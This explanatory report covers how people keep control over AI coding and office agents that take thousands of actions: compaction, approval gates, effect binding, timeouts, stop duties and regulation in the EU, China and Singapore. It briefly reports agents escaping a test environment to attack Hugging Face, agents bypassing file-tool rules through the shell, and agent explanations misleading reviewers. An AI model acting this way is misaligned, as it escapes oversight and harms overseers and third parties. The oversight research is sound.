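# Keeping human control over AI agents that take thousands of actions

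## How agents act, and what it means to be able to intervene

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like run a command, edit a file, or send a message. Two widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and repair software. A developer describes a task in a sentence or two, and the agent works until it finishes or needs an answer from the developer.

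Intervenability is a person's practical ability to prevent, stop, redirect or undo what an agent does. The simplest way to secure it is per-action approval, which requires a person to agree to each step before it runs. This works well enough when an agent takes five steps, but agents now take hundreds or thousands on a single task. Developers have responded with automatic reviewers, isolated environments, saved states and stop commands. Each lets a person intervene in some ways but not others, depending on where it fits in the process by which an agent acts.

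### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, gives an example of a small coding task that contains every part of that process. The developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file.

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text for the model to read: the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. This text is the context.
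2. The model reads the context and produces a request to run the tests. A request is all it produces. The model generates text, and text alone changes nothing on the computer.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and runs the command. Three tests fail.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle then repeats. The model issues calls to read two files and receives their contents. It then issues a call to edit one of them and another to rerun the tests, and all three tests pass. Its next message contains no tool call, so the loop ends. Each tool call is one action, so the developer's sentence led to five actions. Everything from the instruction to the final stop is one run.

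Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a model that either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, and a harness that executes the call and appends the output to the model's input. In both products, the harness controls what happens between the request and its execution. In Claude Code, a developer can add a small program, called a hook, that inspects each call before it runs and can reject it. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model typically responds by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed.

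The context grows with every action, and hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that a model can handle in one query. Near that limit, the harness performs context compaction, replacing the older part of the conversation with something shorter so the agent can continue. Claude Code summarizes the older history and keeps the most recent exchanges. Codex substitutes a smaller list of items, one of which is encrypted, so a user cannot find out exactly what the model has carried forward by reading the list.

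Compaction matters for control because it shortens instructions along with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness re-inserts with each query. If the developer's first message included "leave the payment code alone", that instruction may be missing from the context four hundred actions later, even though nobody withdrew it. A hook that rejects edits to the payment folder would still work, because it runs in the harness and doesn't depend on the model's context.

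This is not rare in long work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex (a session is one continuing conversation, which may hold several requests). At least one compaction occurred in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Of all compactions, 86.5% happened while the agent was in the middle of its work, not when the user sent a new message, so when an early instruction disappears, the person who gave it is probably doing something else.

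### Four powers around one action

The model proposes an action, the harness checks it and runs it, the effect occurs, the result returns to the context, and the model proposes the next action. The four powers in the definition of intervenability apply at different points in this sequence.

A person can prevent a single action after the agent proposes it and before it is executed. A person can also stop the whole run at any moment, but this doesn't reverse what has already happened. Redirecting keeps the run going but changes its course with a new instruction, which has no effect until the model next reads its context. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, a message sent while the agent was working arrived with the next tool result. If the agent is waiting on a command that takes twenty minutes, the model won't see the correction until the command finishes, unless the person also interrupts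 it. Undoing is possible only after an action has had an effect.

Now suppose that an agent makes a bad edit to a settings file and emails a wrong price to a customer.

| Power | When it works | The file edit | The email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | After the proposal, before execution | The file stays as it was | The customer receives nothing |
| Stop | At any point in the run | The bad edit remains; no more follow | The customer has the email; no more follow |
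| Redirect | When the model next reads its context | The agent can repair the file if it can recover the old text | The agent can send a correction |
| Undo | After the effect | A saved copy restores the file | Nothing removes the price from the customer's knowledge |

A person who notices both mistakes a minute later can use the same stop button and message box for each, but has a much better chance of fixing the file than the email. Only stopping the agent before it sent the email would have fully prevented the harm.

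Neither restoring a file nor refusing an action stops the run. An agent that finds its edit missing may well make it again, and an agent whose action is refused tries another approach, which may be better or worse than the first. Stopping the run can leave work half done, with one file changed and the file that depends on it not yet updated.

The file and the email differ in how far their effects can be undone. An effect is reversible if someone can erase it, for example by restoring an overwritten file from a saved copy. It is compensable if it remains but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as when an agent publishes a company's confidential source code and strangers copy it. The tool an agent uses does not determine which category an effect falls into. A second email can correct a wrong meeting time sent in the first,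 but it cannot offset the disclosure of a patient's medical record.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The method also assessed each call separately, so it could not detect harm from a series of steps that are each harmless alone.

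### How long runs are now

Most runs are short. Anthropic measured "turns" in Claude Code, each lasting from when the agent starts work on a message until it stops for any reason. The median was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

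Newer data show a similar distribution. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with 2 million tool calls from public software projects, up to September 2026. For Claude Code, it reports a median turn of about 20 seconds, a 90th percentile under a minute and a half, and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. The developers in the dataset are early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so turns in a company's private codebase may look different.

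Durations don't show how many actions a person would have to judge. The *TraceLab* logs, which run to June 2026, do:

| | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per request | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Actions per session | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Working time per request | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes |

These developers used agents for research on computer systems and probably use them more heavily than most people do, since their 99th percentile for working time is close to Anthropic's 99.9th. A request is the same as a run when the user asks once and accepts the result. A developer who corrects the agent along the way spreads one task over several requests, so the session figure is a better guide in that case. The mean session has 101 actions, four times the median, because a few very long sessions contain a large share of all actions. Approving every action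 is bearable in the typical request, which has two actions, but becomes a problem in the longest requests and sessions.

The numbers are even larger outside these logs. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a simulated user who gives requirements bit by bit. In one of the longest trials, the agent took over 1,000 steps, while the simulated user sent 27 messages and made 332 tool calls to inspect the work. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on a project by the coding company Cursor in which hundreds of coordinated agents worked on a web browser for a week without human guidance.

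One person may also have several runs going at once. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, and a growing number of its researchers use four or more agents at the same time. The length of a single run therefore understates how much one person has to keep track of.

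### Being able to intervene and having to approve

A person can intervene at any action if the set-up gives them some usable power over whatever the agent does next. This doesn't require them to approve every action. Approving each one is a chore they must repeat even when an action needs no thought, and the work grows with the length of the run.

Approving each action is one way to keep the ability to intervene, but not the only way. The harness can let file edits through without approval, because a saved copy makes them reversible, and hold emails until someone approves them. If the 0.8% figure held for a session of 1,438 actions, about a dozen would be irreversible. The rate comes from different traffic, so this gives an order of magnitude at best. Under per-action approval, those dozen requests would be scattered among more than 1,400 others. A gate that held only the irreversible actions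 would require about a dozen approvals, but the hard part is getting the harness to recognize those actions beforehand.

A person watching an agent sees most of its actions only after they have happened. In the *TraceLab* data, the median tool call finished in 0.3 seconds, and the model took about five seconds to produce its next step. The person can stop or redirect the run before the next action, or undo what can be undone, but can prevent an action only if the harness holds it before it runs.

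Approval does not guarantee the ability to intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when risks call for it. They hold that intervening requires both the understanding to recognize when to act and the control to carry out the action. A developer who approves a command without knowing what it does has control but lacks that understanding. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

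Experienced users appear to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let all actions through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among newer users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction under either strategy. A higher interruption rate also doesn't establish that people interrupt the right actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage is not a separate category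 among the five reasons Anthropic lists.

Human control also depends heavily on whether the agent asks when it is unsure, and the evidence on this conflicts. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their sessions, with the agent asking in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in 4.5%. If their result is closer to the truth, a person who no longer approves each action has to notice most problems without the agent asking.

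Product defaults have moved in the same direction as experienced users. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the approval prompt with an automatic check of each action in new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The harness can still block any action, but the person no longer has to approve each one. In February, Anthropic had advised policymakers against requiring humans to approve every action, arguing that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the agent and gains from fewer prompts. It proposed that requirements should depend on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, which is harder for a regulator to check than the presence of an approval button.

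## What laws and official guidance require

None of the three official texts that bear most directly on agents requires people to approve every action an agent takes, a requirement Anthropic has advised policymakers against. The texts are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a set of Implementation Opinions that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026, and Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI. They differ a good deal in legal force, and one paragraph of Article 14 does require people to check individual decisions in a narrow field.

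### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Article 14, on human oversight, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

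Paragraph 3 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An agent that works alone for an hour presumably needs more oversight than a program that suggests a word, but the paragraph does not measure oversight by the number of decisions a person approves. A provider could argue that firm limits on what the agent can access suit it better than frequent approval prompts.

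Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For instance, they must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Under point (d), they must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This comes close to a per-action rule because they must have this power every time, but point (d) doesn't require them to approve each output beforehand.

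The word "reverse" is harder to apply to an agent's actions. It fits a credit score or a recommendation, which has no effect until a person acts on it. But a person can't reverse a decision to email a customer once the email has gone out. So for irreversible actions, point (d) may well require a gate before execution, even though it doesn't mention one. This is an inference from the wording, and no authority has had to enforce the article because it does not apply yet.

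Point (e) requires that a person be able to intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state. A sudden stop can leave work half done, so designing a safe halt is a separate engineering problem. The legal scholar Perez (2026) adds in *The Law of Stop* that the requirement doesn't specify who may stop the system, when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

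Only paragraph 5 requires people to check individual decisions. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can set this requirement aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The software may compare one face with thousands of others, but the two people check only the match that the deployer wants to act on. For an agent, the closest equivalent would be to require human approval before a consequential step, but not for the hundreds of searches and calculations behind it.

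### Which agents Article 14 covers, and from when

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include the administration of justice and access to education. Classification depends on the system's purpose, not on how many actions it takes. An agent that ranks job applicants falls under Article 14 even if it takes only five actions, but one that takes a thousand actions without a pause may not.

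*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by whether they are high-risk. It marks recruitment agents as high-risk, along with agents that handle invoices and accounts if they assess people's creditworthiness. It does not mark coding agents as high-risk, although other duties may apply to them, such as transparency rules and the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. Claude Code and Codex therefore probably fall outside Article 14 in ordinary use. This makes it harder to learn from experience, because people have used long-running agents most visibly for coding, while the law's oversight rules will mostly govern other kinds of agent.

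Article 14 also lies some way in the future. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these dates for the high-risk rules:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I

Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers said they moved the dates because delays in technical standards and national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They did not change the oversight duties. The European Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and none are marked in Article 14.

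The rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so whether an older agent must comply could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

The same regulation added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a new Annex XIV. The annex lists codes that assessment bodies use to state which kinds of system they want to be authorized to check, and it includes agentic AI as an example under a code for emerging technologies. It doesn't define the term or attach any oversight duty to it.

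Technical standards may matter more than the annex. European standards bodies are drafting one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Nannini and colleagues reported that the new standard was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. The final version could define "proportionate" oversight more specifically, for example by requiring approval for certain kinds of action.

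### China's three kinds of decision

China's text addresses agents by name. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions jointly on 8 May 2026. Point 6, in the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

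- decisions reserved exclusively for the user
- decisions that need the user's authorization
- decisions the agent makes autonomously

Users are to keep a right to know and "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions". Agents must not do anything the user hasn't authorized.

"Ultimate decision-making authority" can't mean that the user must approve everything, because the third category covers autonomous decisions, and a decision that waits for approval isn't autonomous. The final say must therefore include something weaker, such as a power to veto, stop or undo. A final say is of very little use after an irreversible action, so a sensible regulator would place most of those actions in the first two categories. But point 6 doesn't assign any decisions to the categories. Geopolitechs raises questions such as whether an agent may make a payment or delete files on its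 own, and the Opinions leave them to later rules.

The Opinions are more a policy document than a set of enforceable duties. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), carried on the Chinese government's website, calls them "implementation guidelines". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents them as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for adoption of agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027. A rule requiring a person to approve every action would be hard to reconcile with that target.

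Binding requirements may still follow in individual sectors. The Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For everyday office and entertainment uses, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. Under this scheme, an approval rule could apply to medical agents but not to agents that book restaurants.

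### Singapore's checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most practical of the three texts but has the least legal force. IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. It calls the framework a "living document" that collects current best practices, and its recommendations are guidance on what organizations "should" or "could" do.

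IMDA's framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action: the agent proposes and the human operates. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, and at the fourth, a person only observes it. IMDA doesn't require any particular level, and it describes continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale.

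What it recommends is approval at "significant checkpoints". It gives four grounds for one:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, including permanent deletion, payments and sending communications
- unusual behavior, for example when an agent opens a database outside its work
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price

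The request should be short and make the risk clear. For a high-risk action, the organization can require a written justification before the reviewer decides. If the approval system fails, for example, because nobody can reach the supervisor, the framework recommends denying the action by default.

According to a case study, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking by default. It asks before it edits files, but the approval then lasts for the rest of the session. Approval of a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent for that command or project. A single approval may therefore cover hundreds of later actions. CodeBuddy can ask again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for example if a developer has allowed it to fetch a web page and a later command fetches the page and also writes an unexpected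 file.

IMDA also wants organizations to audit the reviewers. It suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, because a very low override rate or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If one in a hundred of an agent's proposals is wrong, a perfectly careful reviewer overrides 1% of them, but a careless reviewer could have the same rate. The override rate means little unless the organization also knows how many proposals were wrong.

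| Text | Legal force | Approval before an action | Power to stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions | A way to halt in a safe state; power to override or reverse outputs |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Government policy; binding standards may follow | For decisions that the user reserves or must authorize | The user has the final say over autonomous actions |
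| Singapore's framework | Guidance | At significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions | The human can pause the agent or take over at some levels of involvement |

### What should a law require?

Requiring human approval for every action has few defenders in these texts, but there is a serious case for it. The rule makes somebody accountable for each action. If an agent closes a customer's account, the customer can ask who allowed it, and there is a record of that person's approval. The rule also lets a person stop harm before it happens, which is the only protection that works for an email containing a patient's medical record. And because every action waits for approval, nobody has to recognize the dangerous ones in advance.

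These benefits depend on a reviewer who understands the request and is still paying attention, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives reason to doubt that this holds during long runs. Once attention lapses, recorded consent no longer means much and gives only the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warned about. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's many small actions can have a severe combined effect even though each one looks trivial. Even a tireless reviewer who approves them one at a time may never see the pattern.

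Anthropic's advice against such a rule looks reasonable in this light, even given its commercial interest. IMDA, which doesn't sell an agent, reached a similar view, but the current version of its guidance draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, so its support is only partly independent. The arguments from Baum and colleagues, who work at universities and a research center, carry more weight here because they don't depend on a vendor's judgment of its own prompts.

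Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart. He argues that scholarship on human oversight studies what people do inside automated decisions but neglects who has authority to order a stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. He proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where someone could halt an agent, plus emergency authority to order a halt at the infrastructure level.

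The wording is "each site" because control over an agent is divided among many parties. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A rule that gave a stop button only to OpenAI's staff would not have helped much during those four days.

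Perez also used two language models to classify reports of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. This probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, since a stop that comes early enough leaves no harm to report. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional element. If that is right, giving someone the authority to stop an agent will often achieve little unless the law also requires equipment that works.

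A duty to be able to stop an agent limits how long a harmful run continues, but it does little about a single action, which is usually over before anyone can stop it. For an irreversible action, a safeguard has to intervene before the action executes.

In the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues describe, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" before the run begins, setting the rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions under which the agent will work. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. So she writes down those commitments in advance, along with the conditions under which the agent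 must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda.

They present this as a supplement to intervention during the run, because the escalation conditions determine when a person steps in. They also argue that it fits Article 14. The proportionality rule in paragraph 3 permits that reading, though an agenda without a working stop would still fall short of paragraph 4. In their view, the person who set the agenda remains answerable for what the agent does, regardless of fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Many people will find that harsh when the agent disobeys a clear instruction. It does answer the worry that nobody is responsible without per-action approval, but it is a moral claim, and a court could decide otherwise.

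The weakness is that the head of the research group may not think to forbid something until the agent has done it, which is fine for a clumsy reply but much worse for a leaked manuscript. Compaction can also remove the agenda's rules if they exist only in the model's context. IMDA recommends enforcing limits through fixed rules at the system level, especially for higher-risk actions, so that an agent that must not use a tool cannot call it. But software can block a tool far more easily than it can recognize a breach of confidence in an ordinary reply.

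Per-action approval is still easier for a regulator to check. But an inspector can test compliance with the duty Perez proposes by starting a harmless run, ordering a stop, and seeing what keeps running.

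## How an approval gate works, and what it costs over a long run

An approval gate is a point where the harness holds an action until a person or program allows it. The two-person check in Article 14, the authorized decisions in China's Opinions and the checkpoints in Singapore's framework all need one. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of approval during the run in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They note that a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

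### One payment through the gate

Suppose an office agent handling a company's supplier invoices proposes to pay invoice 4711. The proposal is a tool call, and the harness has to intercept it before the payment tool runs. This works only if the agent has no other way to make the payment. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In 77 of them, the harness's rules covered its built-in file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could run a delete command in the shell instead.

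The harness then compares the call with its rules. An allow rule lets a matching action run without review, a deny rule blocks it, and most other actions go to a reviewer. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) adds another outcome: if the harness can't yet assess the risk, it holds the action until more information arrives.

Joshi (2026) argues in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a harness should check deny rules first and that no later check should be able to overturn them. Otherwise, an "always allow" that the user clicked last month can override a prohibition they added today. Joshi's own harness doesn't fully meet this standard yet, so the standard is probably harder to meet than it sounds.

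Shell commands are especially hard to match, because small differences in the text can change what a command does. One solution Joshi describes is to read each command twice. A strict reading decides whether it can run without asking the user, and a looser one looks for anything that might be dangerous. But a user can undo this protection with one broad rule. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers any Python program.

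No rule covers the payment, so the harness suspends it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves the complete call, including its parameters and a risk assessment, and notifies the approver. The system needs the saved copy because the approver may answer hours later, after a restart. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested this on Deep Agents, a framework for building agents. A pending request survived when the rebuilt agent used the same store of saved states, and disappeared when the store was empty.

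Next, the reviewer sees the request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* that reviewers see the action, its likely impact, the history of the run and the agent's reasoning. That reasoning can mislead the reviewer, because the agent may be mistaken about what it is doing or an attacker may have manipulated it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that software outside the agent's reach should generate the request from the call itself and mark the agent's explanation as untrusted.

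In the test, 15 language models reviewed the same harmful requests in both forms. The models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the generated request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests in the generated form, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the size of the effect on human reviewers is unknown. But if the agent's description leaves out a second recipient, a person who sees only that description can't notice it either.

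The reviewer's answer must then reach the right request. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system in which several agents can wait for approval at once, and each request has a unique identifier used to route the reply. Approvals are more easily lost when requests are bundled. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found cases in which a reviewer approved two cancellations in one reply and only one went through, while separate replies lost none. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* reports worse failures in four of six workflows with batched review. Three calls ran before anyone saw a request for approval, and one ran after the reviewer had rejected it.

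The system in *Right to History* (2026) runs all its checks again on an approved action, such as a payment, before executing it, because the agent's permissions may have changed while the action was waiting for approval.

Finally, the harness logs the decision. AWS recommends recording who decided, why and when. *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that if approval happens in a separate system, the log may record the outcome but not the evidence the reviewer saw. An auditor would then know that somebody approved invoice 4711 but not which account number they were shown, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the reviewer was careless or the request was misleading.

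### When nobody answers

If the reviewer has gone home, the harness can keep waiting or time out. Four of the five harnesses Joshi tested on this point wait indefinitely. Joshi's rule is that a running harness should never answer for the person, which rules out denying the action after a timeout. AWS, by contrast, lists missing timeouts as a design mistake because agents then stall indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. In *Right to History*, a timeout counts as a rejection, and in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), it cancels the step.

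For a long run, denying a request after a timeout seems the better choice, provided the message to the model is accurate. If the message reads "the user refused", the model may abandon the task or look for another way to pay. If it reads "nobody answered", the model can set the payment aside and list it for the morning. Joshi also wants every refusal message to identify its source, such as a person, a rule or the absence of a reviewer. For runs that start with nobody there, such as scheduled overnight jobs, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that needs approval.

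Denying an action can cause harm. An unpaid invoice can incur a late fee, and a missing step can leave a change half finished. The safe default therefore depends on the action, though silence should probably never count as approval for an irreversible one.

### The approved action must be the one that runs

Something may change the call between the reviewer's click and the payment. Effect binding guards against this by making an approval valid only for the exact action the reviewer saw. If any argument changes, the approval lapses. Kodathala and colleagues compare effect binding to the European rules for online payments, under which a customer's approval code works only for the amount and payee on the screen.

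They built a gateway, a program that runs on a different machine from the agent, which binds approvals as follows:

1. The gateway rewrites the proposed call in a standard form, Δ, so that the same action always produces the same text.
2. It computes a fingerprint, h(Δ), with a hash function. Changing a single digit of the account number produces a different fingerprint.
3. The reviewer reads the request on a phone, which signs a message that includes h(Δ) and a one-time approval number.
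4. The gateway executes the stored Δ. If the agent submits a different version, Δ′, the gateway finds that h(Δ′) ≠ h(Δ) and runs nothing.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that in this design an action can run under an approval only if the person approved that same action beforehand. The proof assumes that only the owner can register the approving device, that the approval page shows the request accurately, and that the reviewer decides from the trusted details instead of the agent's explanation. No proof can establish the third assumption, because it concerns human behavior.

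Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and similar systems for running agents, and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed partly, and in the other four something could still change the action after approval. In five mechanisms, restoring the run to an earlier saved state let an approval that had already taken effect work again, which could pay invoice 4711 twice. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor because they are proprietary.

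The facts behind an approval may change even if the call stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a person approves an invoice payment, and the company then blocks the vendor. The call's arguments are identical, but the approval should lapse. The paper proposes tying each approval to one execution and to the relevant state of the world at the time of approval. Someone has to decide what counts as relevant. If the system checks too little, it pays a blocked vendor, and if it checks too much, harmless changes cancel approvals and the reviewer has to decide again.

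### Letting independent work continue

The agent could reconcile the other invoices while 4711 waits. In dependency-aware holding, the harness holds one action and whatever depends on it, while the rest of the work continues. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives a notice that the action is pending, works on something else, and gets the decision in a later message.

The harness can work out which actions can go ahead by having each tool declare what it reads and changes. Two actions are independent if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026) uses such declarations to run slow tool calls in parallel, and the same test should work for approvals. The harness treats a tool without a declaration as touching everything, so that tool has to wait. This is safe, but a shell command can touch almost anything, so a coding agent probably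 gains less than an agent with narrow tools for invoices and payments.

Some dependencies between actions are easy to miss. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily budget of 10. Two agents each propose a transfer of 1 credit, from different accounts. The transfers look independent, but only one fits the budget. If the second goes through while the first is waiting for approval, the approval for the first will be out of date when it arrives, because the budget is spent.

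Peng and Wu simulated this with one transfer that waited for approval, 16 unrelated transfers, and one competitor for the same budget:

| During the wait, the system | Unrelated transfers finished | The held transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Holds everything | 0 of 16 | Goes through after approval |
| Holds nothing else and checks the budget again afterwards | 16 of 16 | Fails, because the competitor used the budget |
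| Holds only transfers from the same budget | 16 of 16 | Goes through after approval |
| Reserves the money for the held transfer | 16 of 16 | Goes through after approval |

Of the last two designs, the hold makes the competitor wait and then denies it, whereas the reservation denies it immediately. Both slowed down badly under heavy load. With 64 teams and a tenth of all transfers waiting for approval, the hold let only 7.5% of unrelated transfers finish during the wait, and the reservation 12.4%. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to overhead in the prototype. The experiment used scripted transfers, and the heavy-load test simulated an approval delay of one second. A real reviewer takes much longer, which leaves more time for other work and for something to invalidate the approval.

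### The reviewer's time

Dependency-aware holding saves the agent's time but not the reviewer's, which depends on the number of requests and how long each decision takes. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, and 720 had to cross its boundary. OpenAI sent those 720 to an automatic reviewer, but with manual approval each would have interrupted a person. The proportion of actions that must cross the boundary varies with the task and with how the developer configures the sandbox.

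The snapshot has no decision times, so those have to come from a different study. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median of 16.3 seconds with a conventional approval prompt and 33.2 seconds with one that also explained the action's consequences. Multiplying the counts by these times gives:

| Actions that need approval | At 16.3 seconds each | At 33.2 seconds each |
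|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 45 hours | 92 hours |
| The 720 outside the sandbox | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours |

These totals are rough. A few very slow decisions would push the true total above the median decision time multiplied by the number of requests. The participants were also volunteers who judged simulated office tasks, so developers reviewing code may be faster or slower. But holding only the 720 removes 93% of the requests however long each decision takes, so a reviewer could spend twice as long on each remaining request and still finish in about a seventh of the 45 hours.

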